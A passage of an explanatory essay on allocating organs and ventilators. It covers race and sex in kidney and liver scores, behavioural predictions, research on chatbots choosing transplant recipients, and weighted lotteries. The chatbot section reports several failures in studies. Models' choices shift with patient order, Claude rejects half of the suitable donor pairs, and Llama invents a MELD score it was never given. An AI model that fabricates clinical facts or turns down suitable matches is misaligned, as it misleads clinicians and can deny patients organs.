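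In October 2024 the network removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index and recalculated the other weights. This was part of a broader trend in American medicine, which KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes. The new index no longer penalises the 87%, but it doesn't identify the 13%, which a genetic test of the donor would do.

### A liver cancer score without age, sex or race

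Some designers now leave such variables out from the start. Liu, Neckermann and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Liver Transplant Allocation for Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, used the records of 30,565 US liver cancer patients to build a score for the survival benefit of a transplant over five years:

score = 0.65 × (MELD − 6) + 1.99 × (tumour burden − 2.25) + 0.68 × log₂(AFP)

Tumour burden combines the number of tumours with the size of the largest. AFP is a blood protein that many liver cancers produce. The median predicted benefit was 14.5 months for patients who scored below 10 and 35.4 months for those who scored 30 or more.

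The researchers left out age, sex, race and the cause of the liver disease to reduce bias and make the score easier to adopt. They report that adding age, sex and race back did not meaningfully improve its accuracy or change the ranking of patients, but give no figures. The concordance index of 0.91 is also little help, because it compares the score with the benefit that a larger model predicted, not with how long patients lived.

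Age may have mattered little because the patients were close in age, with an average of 59 and a standard deviation of only 7.5 years. Leaving age out could reduce accuracy much more on a list that included many people in their twenties and thirties. Age makes a difference of hundreds of days in the UK's liver score.

The score leaves out sex but still contains MELD, so it isn't neutral between women and men. The paper is inconsistent about which version of MELD is used. It gives MELD 3.0 in its summary, which would bring sex back in through the 1.33 points, but the original formula in its methods section, which would bring back the problem with creatinine. Under the original formula, the woman with a creatinine of 1.2 would score 1.4 points below the man with the same kidney function and tumours, or about a month less of predicted benefit.

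### Why add sex and remove race?

The usual reason for treating sex and race differently is that women have less muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine. The network even lets the sex used in MELD follow hormone treatment, so a patient recorded as male at birth who takes feminising hormones can count as female, which makes sense if sex is a proxy for muscle. Race is a much vaguer proxy. A man with one Black parent and one white parent could have had a GFR of 21.5 or 18.6 from the same blood sample, depending on whether he was recorded as Black or white.

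But the sex term also applies a group average to individuals, so it is wrong for a muscular woman much as the race multiplier was wrong for many Black patients. The biological argument shows only that sex is a better proxy than race.

Accuracy does not clearly favor either side. In its developers' tests, the 2021 kidney formula somewhat underestimated measured kidney function in Black people and overestimated it in others. Choosing variables strictly for accuracy might therefore have kept race in the formula in some form, and would certainly add age to MELD. Di Napoli and colleagues found that candidates aged 65 or over were 3.5 times as likely to die within 180 days as those under 36, whereas the adjusted difference between women and men was only about 10%. They argue for adding age, which MELD 3.0 still leaves out.

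The changes to MELD and to the GFR formula both gave higher priority to patients who had been losing out. This is a reasonable principle, but it concerns fair access more than prediction, and it is not always a reason to avoid using race. A high creatinine lowers a patient's priority for a ventilator but raises it for a kidney. The same race correction that delayed Black patients' placement on the kidney list would have lowered some Black patients' SOFA scores and improved their chance of getting a ventilator.

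Much of this argument would be unnecessary if hospitals also measured cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys clear from the blood. Its level depends much less on muscle than creatinine's does, and combining the two in one formula gives a more accurate estimate of kidney function without using race. But the test costs more than creatinine, and hospitals checking ten-year-old records to restore patients' lost waiting time will seldom find a cystatin C result.

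## Machine learning and chatbots as judges of who gets an organ

Cystatin C would improve organ allocation by measuring kidney function better. Machine learning might also improve allocation by finding patterns in patient records that a short formula misses, but it has played little part in ranking patients so far. The scores described above are regression formulas, and as of December 2026, no national allocation rule appears to use a neural network or a language model.

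Researchers are trying machine learning on narrower tasks. Bhat's *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) covers talks in Toronto on matching organs to patients, predicting survival, and problems with data quality and fairness. Penn LDI's *Virtual Doctors and Kidney Transplantation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people with advanced kidney disease reported stronger intentions to discuss a transplant with their own doctor after talking to a virtual kidney specialist.

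A model could also help a surgeon decide whether to accept an organ. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of living five years with the liver on offer and an 80% chance with a better one, but a 15% chance of dying before a better one arrives. Waiting gives a 68% chance (0.85 × 0.80), so the surgeon should accept. Such a model advises on one patient instead of ranking many, and the surgeon can ignore it. It is unclear how many hospitals use machine learning in this way.

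### Does machine learning predict survival better?

Machine learning has so far brought almost no gain for kidneys. In Matsuura and colleagues' tests, deep neural networks had no clear advantage over a linear model. The tests compared patients who had received kidneys from the same donor. This is harder than prediction across all transplants, where a model can look accurate partly because it identifies good donor kidneys. It is also more realistic, because allocation means choosing between candidates for the same donor's kidney.

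A more flexible model also cannot use facts that nobody recorded. Much of what determines survival, such as infections and rejection, happens after the operation. Bhat reports that AI is most useful when it combines several kinds of data or follows patients over time. A model with years of scans and blood tests might therefore predict survival better than a regression, but it might also be most accurate for patients who see doctors often.

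Predictions for livers could also be improved, since Goudsmit and colleagues' model predicted survival after a transplant rather poorly. It is unclear how much machine learning could help.

### Predicting drinking and missed medication

Adding the patient's likely behaviour could improve the predictions. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, cite evidence that a return to drinking is the strongest available predictor of death after a liver transplant. They imagine two patients who are both twice as likely as average to reject a new liver within a year, Patient N because of the immune system and Patient B because of a tendency to miss medication. The question is whether a score that gives N lower priority should do the same to B.

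The main argument for scoring patients on their risk of stopping medication is that a liver lost early does equally little good whatever the reason. Suppose recipients who keep taking their medication live 12 years on average and those who stop live 4. A patient with a 10% risk of stopping can expect 11.2 years, and one with a 30% risk can expect 9.6. A score that ignores this risk loses an expected 1.6 years of life each time it picks the second patient over the first.

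Transplant teams already make such predictions informally. Under UK guidelines, they should select patients who are likely to attend follow-up and not return to harmful drinking. The UK liver score may also reflect behaviour unintentionally, because it includes hepatitis C, which is more common among people who inject drugs. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues point out that doctors also predict opioid misuse and self-harm. But those predictions are partly meant to protect the patient, whereas B doesn't benefit when the liver goes to someone else.

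It is harder to argue that B deserves lower priority. A patient who dies without a transplant never has the chance to take or miss the medication, so using the score would punish them for something they have not done. One reply is that B may be responsible for past choices that made missed doses more likely. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues think holding patients accountable in advance is difficult to justify, and they base their case on the benefit.

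That case depends on accuracy. Suppose 20 of 100 patients would stop taking their medication, and a model flags 70% of them but also 20% of the other 80. It flags 14 patients correctly and 16 wrongly, so more than half of the patients it flags would have kept taking their medication. If the flagged patients never receive a liver, nobody will find out which of them were flagged wrongly.

Even an accurate model may penalise people for their circumstances. A patient may miss doses because the clinic is far away, their housing is unstable or they are depressed. A model could learn these causes, or stand-ins for them such as postcode, and move poorer patients down the list. Unlike N's risk, B's is something a hospital can do something about, for example by arranging home visits or treating an addiction. The hospital could use the prediction to decide who needs that help, without changing the ranking.

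Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 UK adults. Most wanted liver allocation to consider predictions of better medication use (78.6%) and lower alcohol use (76.5%). Far fewer wanted it to consider predicted crime (24.7%) or contribution to society (21.2%). Asked about giving a particular patient lower priority, 69.8% accepted it when the patient was predicted to miss medication, and 91.9% accepted it when the prediction was unrelated to behaviour. The researchers found no morally relevant difference between the two kinds of prediction, but the gap suggests that a fair number of people do see one.

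### Chatbots and the public

Language models raise a different problem because they can choose between patients without anyone having specified what should count. A study of how chatbots choose kidney recipients compared them with people who had "no specified medical training", according to *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Penn State University's account of the research. The study did not test doctors, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (September 2026) reported that chatbots choose with more confidence and less nuance than human doctors.

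In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the same cases that people had judged in earlier surveys. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer versions of all nine now exist.

In 14 of the cases, the two patients differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, or number of dependent children. Like most people, the models generally chose younger patients and lighter drinkers. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the patient with fewer children, while GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models chose the patient with more if nothing else differed. The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority's choice, compared with between 0.2% and 6% of a model's answers.

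Another set of cases tested which attribute most affected the choice of patient. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally put age ahead of drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one both drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The DeepSeek models nearly always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or cancer history. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash nearly always chose the lighter drinker.

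The models matched people closely when one patient was better on every count, but often did not when people disagreed with each other. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. Many models would not choose a patient with a more serious criminal record, even when that patient had children to look after and people were willing to choose them.

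However, agreement with the public is a doubtful standard. The US kidney rules do not consider a patient's children, drinking or criminal record, so a chatbot that copied the survey answers would break the rules. The experiments do show that two chatbots can apply different priorities to the same patients, even though nobody chose those priorities.

### Coin flips and changed answers

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 cases with a coin flip as a third option. People chose it in nearly every kind of case, but the models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

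The researchers also changed how they presented the 14 original cases. The table shows the number of cases in which a model then preferred a different patient.

| Model | Each case in a new conversation | Cases in a different order | Patient B described first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
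| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly all the changes were in cases where the patients had different numbers of children. In the cases about age, drinking and cancer, starting a new conversation for each comparison had a larger effect. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled "Patient A".

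One result looks like a fault in the experiment. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At the normal temperature, GPT-4o always gave the kidney to the lighter drinker of two 32-year-olds. At both a lower and a higher temperature, it always chose the heavier drinker, and most of the other models also switched in this case. Raising and lowering the randomness should not have the same effect, so something else, such as the order of the patients, may have changed too.

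To see whether training could make the models more like people, Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best, Qwen 3 14B, predicted 58% of those people's later choices before training and 77% after. A simple decision tree trained on the same choices predicted 78%. The trained language models started to flip coins, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin.

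### Newer models and patients with bad habits

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same researchers, found almost the opposite behaviour. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of which also have successors. Seven of the models ran both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions.

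Two patients need a kidney. Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke, which may have damaged the kidneys, but has stopped and has the same prospects as Patient A. Of the human participants, 67.6% gave the kidney to A, 3.2% gave it to B, and about 29% wanted a random choice. Most of the models opted for a random choice nearly every time, but Llama 4 Scout almost always picked A, and GPT-5.4 mini picked B about a fifth of the time. Models using extended reasoning picked A in 9.4% of their answers, compared with 24.7% for the other models.

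The models and people rated B equally responsible for the habit, with an average of 4.4 out of 5. But the models rated deciding on that basis as more unfair, averaging 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9 for people. The models also chose A less often when B could not easily have known the risks. Without extended reasoning, the share of cases in which they chose A fell from 37.4% when B had known to 12.6% when B had no easy way of finding out. Whether B could have known made little difference to people's answers.

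Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the wording explained the difference from the earlier study, but "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance" produced the same preference for a random choice. They think the results differ because their patients have equal prospects and differ only in a past habit, whereas patients in the earlier study could differ in age or number of children. That is plausible, though the newer models may also behave differently. On this question, the models are closer than the public to the US kidney rules, which do not consider whether a patient used to smoke.

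Even with newer models, the way the software presents the facts can change the result. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 on who should get treatment first. Person A had an 85% chance of success and Person B 82.5%, and success would give either about 20 QALYs. The models divided a probability between the two, then answered again with one added sentence, for example that B came from a lower-income background and A did not.

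In some runs the conversation included the model's earlier answer, and in others the model started afresh. This made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 32 combinations of model and added fact. In 11 of them, the added fact moved the answer further towards B when the earlier answer was included, and in the other five it did so when the model started afresh. A hospital could therefore favour different patients depending on whether its software kept the conversation open, a choice that transplant committees have probably not discussed.

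### Real waiting lists

Most of these patients were invented, but *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used records from the US kidney list to test GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. The paper notes that an institute at Duke University has announced a project on language models for organ allocation.

The first task was to decide whether a kidney suited a patient, based on blood type and how close the donor and patient were in height and weight. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these three criteria without error. The models were right 69% to 78% of the time when they weren't told the criteria. When they were, their accuracy rose to between 80% and 88%, but Claude rejected half of the suitable pairs. Adding worked examples raised Claude's accuracy to 87% and lowered GPT-4o's from 88% to 75%.

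The models then chose one of 15 suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys. When the records left out blood type, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women and ethnic minority patients more often than their share of the list, while Gemini chose men more often. With complete records, the models chose men and women in proportions closer to their shares of the list. These differences alone do not prove bias, since the groups may have differed in waiting time or distance from the donor, and 20 kidneys is a small sample. When the researchers asked the models to rank all the candidates, repeating each request and shuffling the candidates, GPT-4o was the least consistent.

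Language models can also make up missing facts. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), a user asked Llama 3.1 70B to prioritise one of two liver patients. The user gave a MELD score of 28 for a woman with an autoimmune liver disease and no score for a man with alcohol-related disease. Its answer listed her "higher MELD score" as a reason to put her first, where a transplant doctor would have asked for the man's blood tests. The model also counted against him his weight and the chance that his liver would recover if he stopped drinking.

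### Formulas, chatbots and doctors

The usual argument for machines is that they are consistent and fast and leave a record others can audit. Ordinary formulas already have these advantages. The US lung score gives the same patient the same points every time, and anyone with the inputs can check the sum. A model fitted to data can be just as easy to check if it is short enough, like Grand-Clément and colleagues' decision trees for allocating ventilators.

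Chatbots are fast, but their answers can depend on the order of the patients, and their explanations are hard to audit. Hosseini and colleagues read the reasoning that some models wrote before choosing at random. In most of it, the patient's responsibility was acknowledged and then set aside for the sake of fairness. This reasoning is useful evidence, but nobody can recalculate the decision from it. A company can also update its model at any time, which could change a chatbot's priorities without anyone noticing. By contrast, changing the weight of distance in the US lung score by five points took a board vote and caused a public fight.

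Lazarus (2026), in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide*, argues that algorithms can rank candidates quickly but that people must remain accountable for organ allocation. Doctors can notice a wrong entry or a fact the database has no field for, and a patient can ask them for reasons. But doctors disagree with each other, and some push harder for their own patients, which is partly why the US adopted MELD.

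Having a doctor oversee a chatbot may achieve little if the doctor usually accepts its answer. Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model whose answers rarely indicate uncertainty will make users more decisive when they should hesitate. The UK's liver score had the opposite problem, since Sarah Meredith's doctors could not override it and knew little about how it worked.

A safer use of machine learning would be to improve the survival predictions in a published allocation rule. The organisation responsible could use a fixed version of the model, test its calibration in each group of patients before using it, and hear appeals from patients who think their data are wrong. Doctors would still decide whether to accept each organ. For kidneys, though, the gain in accuracy would probably be small.

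## Strict ranking or lottery

Nearly all the allocation rules described so far turn predictions into offers by strict ranking. Under the US lung score, a patient with 40.7 points always comes before one with 40.6, although nobody can predict survival that precisely. A weighted lottery would give the patient with 40.6 points a slightly smaller chance than the other instead of no chance, but it would also sometimes pass over the person more likely to survive.

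### Taurek, Parfit and Broome

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined a rescuer who could save either one stranger or five others. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six an even chance. Five deaths add up to a greater loss than one, but no single person suffers the total. Taurek thought that adding up losses treats people like valuable objects, which we naturally try to save in the greatest number possible.

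The main reason to rank patients by predicted survival is that it increases the total number of survivors over many decisions. When two patients need one ventilator, there is only one person on each side, but a hospital that always picks the patient with better prospects will have more survivors after a hundred such choices. Someone who agrees with Taurek would not count the extra survivors in the policy's favour.

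Taurek argued that a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, and that outsiders' duties must match his, so they have no duty to save the life instead of the arm. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, questioned whether the duties must match. They do not seem to match in a hospital. A patient need not give up a liver to someone with better prospects, but the transplant service may still have a duty to offer it to that person first. Parfit wrote, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," arguing that equal concern requires saving the larger number.

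*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* holds that the number of people saved matters, but that a coin toss may still be right if the groups are nearly the same size, such as 1,000,000 people and 1,000,001.

John Broome gave the best-known account of why a lottery can be fair. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that a utilitarian approach cannot explain when to choose people at random. In his later theory, a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that they get it, and fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to one kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery gives the other a "surrogate satisfaction" in the form of a chance. Broome extended this to unequal claims, reasoning that if equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange to give no chance at all to someone with a slightly weaker claim.

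Fairness in this sense concerns only how people fare compared with each other. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome as saying that fairness is perfectly achieved if every candidate gets the same amount, even if that is nothing. Leaving the ventilator unused would therefore be perfectly fair to both patients. Nobody recommends that, so fairness has to be weighed against other reasons, including the good of saving lives.

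Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that when the choice is between saving one person and saving five, tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but the rescuer should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. The coin would save three people on average, two fewer than saving the five. Tossing a coin between patients with survival chances of 62% and 58% would save only 0.02 fewer lives on average than choosing the patient with the better chance. Because this loss is a hundredth as large, someone could reject the coin in Broome's case and accept it here.

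In *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, Lazenby (2014) objects to weighing the fairness of a lottery against the fairness of its outcome, arguing that fairness in the outcome always comes first. If it is fairer for the patient with the stronger claim to get the organ, this view seems to allow lotteries only when patients' claims are exactly equal.

### Saving the most lives or life-years

In *The Lancet* in 2009, Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel objected that a lottery ignores differences that matter, such as how many people a treatment could save and how long they would live. They defended a "complete lives system" that favours patients with a good prognosis and, partly for fair-innings reasons, adolescents and young adults. It still uses a lottery to choose between patients who are roughly equal on its other principles.

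Persad and Emanuel also helped write widely cited advice on COVID-19 in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025), the advice was that hospitals should aim first to maximise benefits, but should choose at random between patients with similar prognoses instead of treating whoever came first.

Both Broome and these defenders of saving the most lives or life-years accept lotteries in some cases. In practice, they disagree mostly about how similar two patients must be before a lottery should decide between them.

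### The argument from claims

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) apply Broome's theory to algorithms in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. They count any data-driven procedure as machine learning, so their argument covers short formulas like MELD as well as neural networks.

One argument for a weighted lottery is that a fair allocation must give everyone with a claim some chance, and people with stronger claims a better chance. By this standard, strict ranking fails because it gives no chance to anyone below the cut-off, however narrowly they missed it. An equal lottery fails because it ignores the strength of claims. A weighted lottery meets both conditions because it gives each person a chance in proportion to their claim.

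In one of their examples, two patients need a kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%. Always choosing the patient with 51% seems unfair to the other. But they also accept an objection adapted from the philosopher Brad Hooker: if the chances were 99% and 1%, it would be very unfair for the patient with 1% to win a lottery. They therefore suggest a partial lottery. With 20 organs and 100 patients, for example, the top ten patients would get organs outright, and the next 20 would enter a weighted draw for the other ten organs.

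It is doubtful, however, that a patient's chance of survival measures the strength of their claim. Two patients who will both die without a ventilator need it equally. If need creates their claims, the claims are equal, and fairness alone calls for an even chance. The difference in survival is instead a reason to give up some fairness in order to save more lives. For patients with survival chances of 51% and 49%, basing the draw on need rather than survival hardly changes the odds. At 99% and 1%, a draw based on need would still give each patient an even chance, and the case for holding it would rest on the view that saving lives hardly matters.

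### The argument from uncertainty

Jain and colleagues also argue that strict ranking treats predictions as more certain than they are. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular patient. Adding or removing one person's record from the data can sometimes change someone else's prediction a lot. A patient who is unlike anyone in the records may get a confident prediction that is badly wrong.

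One proposal is to train several versions of a model, each on a different random sample of the records. People whom every version selects get the resource. Any remaining supply is allocated by a lottery among people whom only some versions select, with each person's chance proportional to the number of versions that selected them. With 11 versions, a person selected by eight would have twice the chance of a person selected by four.

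Researchers tested a partial lottery on Swiss records of 78,294 unemployed people, using models to predict who would still be out of work after a year. Their hypothetical programme had places for a quarter of them. With one type of model, 64.3% of the people chosen by strict ranking stayed unemployed that long, compared with 64.1% when the lottery decided about a third of the places. The difference was small partly because the model was not very good at distinguishing people who would stay unemployed from those who would not. A hospital would have to repeat the test on its own patients before relying on a similar result.

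### The argument from repeated exclusion

The third part of the argument is that lotteries leave fewer people rejected by everyone. Jain and colleagues note that over 60% of the 100 largest US companies use the same vendor's hiring software. Suppose three employers each make offers to a quarter of the same applicants. If all three use the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no offer, compared with about 42% (0.75³) if each runs its own lottery with equal odds. In the paper's simulations, giving up about 2% of the expected benefit could cut the share of people whom everyone rejected by more than 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

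When employers rank applicants strictly, some applicants get three job offers while others get none, and a lottery spreads the offers more widely. This reasoning applies less well to organs. A patient who receives a liver leaves the list, so ten livers normally go to ten patients under either method. A lottery changes which patients go without a liver but does not reduce their number.

Strict ranking excludes the same kind of patient each time, which could still matter. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score puts many younger patients behind older ones for one liver after another. A lottery would give them some chance at each liver, even before anyone noticed a flaw in the model. Jain and colleagues add that past access to treatment affects present health and life expectancy, so strict ranking can turn earlier disadvantages into later ones. A lottery weighted by the same predictions would reduce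 both problems but not remove them, because patients whom the model underrates would still get too small a chance.

### Fumagalli's case against lotteries

Fumagalli (2021), in *We Should Not Use Randomization Procedures to Allocate Scarce Life-Saving Resources*, answers many arguments for lotteries. A ranking only requires establishing whose claim is stronger, while a weighted lottery also requires establishing by how much. This weakens the argument, sometimes made for lotteries, that they are quick and simple. A chance of treatment also doesn't satisfy anyone's claim to treatment, because a patient who loses the draw and dies has received nothing.

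Fumagalli also thinks that exact ties are too rare to support much use of lotteries, and that nobody has explained how small the difference between patients' claims must be before a lottery becomes fairer than a direct choice. Decision-makers can often reduce bias without a lottery, for example by hiding patients' race and wealth from the people who choose.

The point about ties is weaker for real triage rules than for claims in general. In Jezmir and colleagues' simulation, New York's tiers left 94% of the choices among groups of five patients tied. Fumagalli's preference for direct allocation also depends on decision-makers being able to identify differences reliably, which they often cannot do for ventilators because the SOFA score predicts death so poorly. But the demand for a threshold is fair. Jain and colleagues do not set one, so someone still has to choose the size of their partial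 lottery.

Bond, Sandman and Gustavsson (2025) offer a more limited defence of lotteries in *Using a lottery to resolve indeterminacy when allocating resources*. They consider expensive drugs for rare diseases and suggest a lottery when the available reasons do not settle which drug to fund. They also ask what should happen to the losers, a question that strict ranking also raises but makes easier to overlook.

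### What a lottery costs in lives

Suppose Omar and Petra both need the last ventilator. Omar's predicted chance of survival with it is 62% and Petra's is 58%, and neither will survive without it. A lottery weighted by those figures gives Omar a chance of 62/120, or 51.7%, and Petra 48.3%. The expected survival of whoever wins is

0.517 × 62% + 0.483 × 58% = 60.1%

Always choosing Omar gives a 62% chance of survival, so if the predictions are exact, the lottery saves about two fewer lives per hundred such choices. A coin toss gives 60.0%, so weighting the lottery makes almost no difference here.

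The loss from using a lottery instead of strict ranking changes if the predictions are wrong. In the table, the lottery is the same, with odds based on the predicted chances of survival, but the patients' real chances vary.

| Omar's real chance | Petra's real chance | Survivors per 100 choices, always Omar | Survivors per 100 choices, lottery | Lives lost through the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
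| 62% | 58% | 62.0 | 60.1 | 1.9 |
| 61% | 59% | 61.0 | 60.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 60.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 58% | 62% | 58.0 | 59.9 | −1.9 |

In the last row, the score ranks the two patients in the wrong order, and the lottery saves about two more lives per hundred than strict ranking. This could happen regularly if Petra had chronic kidney disease and the score overstated her risk. Correcting the score would save more lives than the lottery, because always choosing Petra would then save 62 patients per hundred, compared with the lottery's 59.9.

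Uncertainty in the predictions does not by itself reduce the number of lives lost through a lottery, though Jain and colleagues suggest that this loss may be illusory because the predictions are so uncertain. Suppose that in half of all pairs with these predictions, the real gap is 14 points in favour of the patient rated 62%, and in the other half it is 6 points in favour of the patient rated 58%. The score then ranks the wrong patient first in half of the pairs, but the average gap is still 4 points, and the lottery still loses 1.9 lives per hundred choices. The loss is smaller only if the score exaggerates the gap on average. Models often do this when analysts fit them to few records and then apply them to new patients, so a hospital should check calibration before assuming that a lottery loses no lives.

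### Lotteries only for near-ties

A weighted lottery saves considerably fewer lives than strict ranking when patients' chances of survival differ a lot. If one patient has an 80% chance and the other 40%, the lottery selects the second patient a third of the time, and about 13 more people die per hundred choices. A hospital can avoid most of these deaths by holding a draw only when the predictions are close, say within five percentage points.

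Take 100 choices, of which 20 are between patients like Omar and Petra and 80 are between patients at 80% and 40%:

| Rule | Expected survivors |
|---|---|
| Always the best score | 76.4 |
| Weighted lottery for every choice | 65.3 |
| Weighted lottery only within five points | 76.0 |

The lottery for near-ties loses 0.4 lives per hundred choices, compared with 11 for the general lottery. But in the other 80 choices, the patient with a 40% chance of survival still has no chance of getting the ventilator.

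The five-point limit also brings back the problem the lottery was meant to solve, because a patient 4.9 points behind gets nearly an even chance while a patient 5.1 points behind gets none. The hospital could instead reduce the lower-scoring patient's chance gradually, from 50% with equal scores to zero with a ten-point gap. Petra would then get a 30% chance, and the expected number of survivors would be 1.2 lower per hundred choices than under strict ranking.

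With three patients, a near-tie rule also needs a fixed reference point. Suppose Ravi, with a 54% chance, joins Omar and Petra. He is within five points of Petra but not of Omar. If the draw includes everyone within five points of the best score, Ravi is excluded. But if Omar is transferred to another hospital, Ravi has nearly an even chance against Petra, although neither patient's condition has changed.

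### Lotteries for COVID-19 drugs

Hospitals in Pennsylvania have used weighted lotteries for real patients. The state's *Ethical Allocation Framework for Emerging Treatments of COVID-19* suggested giving people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods somewhat better chances. In spring 2020, the hospital group UPMC ran such a lottery for remdesivir, an antiviral drug. White, McCreary and colleagues wrote in *A Multicenter Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce COVID-19 Therapeutics* (2022) that they knew of no earlier weighted lottery for scarce treatments in clinical medicine.

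Each day, staff entered the newly eligible patients from 21 hospitals into one draw. They set a baseline chance from the expected supply and demand, then adjusted it for each patient. Living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and working in an essential job each raised a patient's chance by a quarter of the baseline. Being likely to die within a year from another condition cut the chance by half. Once evidence emerged that the drug was less helpful to patients already on a ventilator, staff cut those patients' chance by half too.

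White and colleagues give the example of a patient who was a nurse's aide from a disadvantaged neighbourhood. The baseline chance in the lottery was 50%, and the increases for the patient's job and neighbourhood raised it to 75%. A computer then drew a number from 1 to 100, and any number up to 75 would win. It drew 11, so the patient won.

Over 24 days of shortage, 93 eligible patients needed the drug and UPMC had 55 courses. The lottery changed the average chances as follows:

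| Patients | Chance in an equal lottery | Chance in the weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Essential workers | 47% | 60% |
| From disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 48% | 57% |
| Likely to die within a year | 42% | 26% |
| On a ventilator or similar support | 70% | 57% |

Black and white patients won the lottery at almost the same rate, 61% and 59%. Black patients were twice as likely to live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, which improved their odds, but doctors also judged more of them likely to die within a year (14%, compared with 6% of white patients), which lowered them. The difference in doctors' judgements could be due to chance, but White and colleagues warn that relying on those judgements could introduce bias.

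UPMC later held a larger lottery for an antibody treatment that protected people whose immune systems responded poorly to vaccines. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first delivery contained 450 doses. More than 200,000 people might have qualified, so a committee limited the draw to the 10,834 with the weakest immune systems. Those from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries instead of one, and 7.3% of them won a dose, compared with 3.5% of the others.

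But only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, even though UPMC had set up 22 treatment centres and arranged transport for some patients. Another 181 declined the drug, and staff could not reach 86. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners.

Neither study compared deaths under the lottery with deaths under a ranking, so neither shows how many more patients, if any, died because a lottery was used. That difference would depend on how much the drugs helped each group. Patients who lost the remdesivir draw could also still receive other hospital care, unlike a patient who loses a draw for the last ventilator.

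### The UK's random liver draw

The UK's liver scheme uses a random draw for a different reason, to reserve a share of livers for patients whose blood tests do not reflect how ill they are. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 491 of the 4,910 livers that reached the draw went to this group first, exactly 10%. These figures exclude the first COVID-19 wave and livers that were only for children.

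The draw decides between two groups of patients, not between individuals. It avoids having to say how many days of predicted survival are worth as much as, for example, relief from repeated infections, but someone still has to choose the 10% share of first offers. The group given that share made up about 7% of new adult registrations for non-urgent transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years, so it received somewhat more first offers than its share of patients. Surgeons transplanted 209 of the 491 livers into patients from the group. The others were still available to patients later in the offering process.

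If the scheme adopts the draft review's plan to put everyone in one ranking, it will replace this open division of the supply with a judgement about how many points each condition deserves.

### Distrust of chance

Many people dislike leaving medical treatment to luck. Thomas and colleagues surveyed 15,380 people in 14 countries in 2020 and 2021. They described a clinic with 500 doses of COVID-19 vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half the respondents heard that a lottery would decide, and the other half that independent doctors would pick the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, the lottery got an average rating of 37 and the doctors 61. The doctors' average rating was higher in every country, although ratings of the lottery ranged from 21 in Chile to 62 in India.

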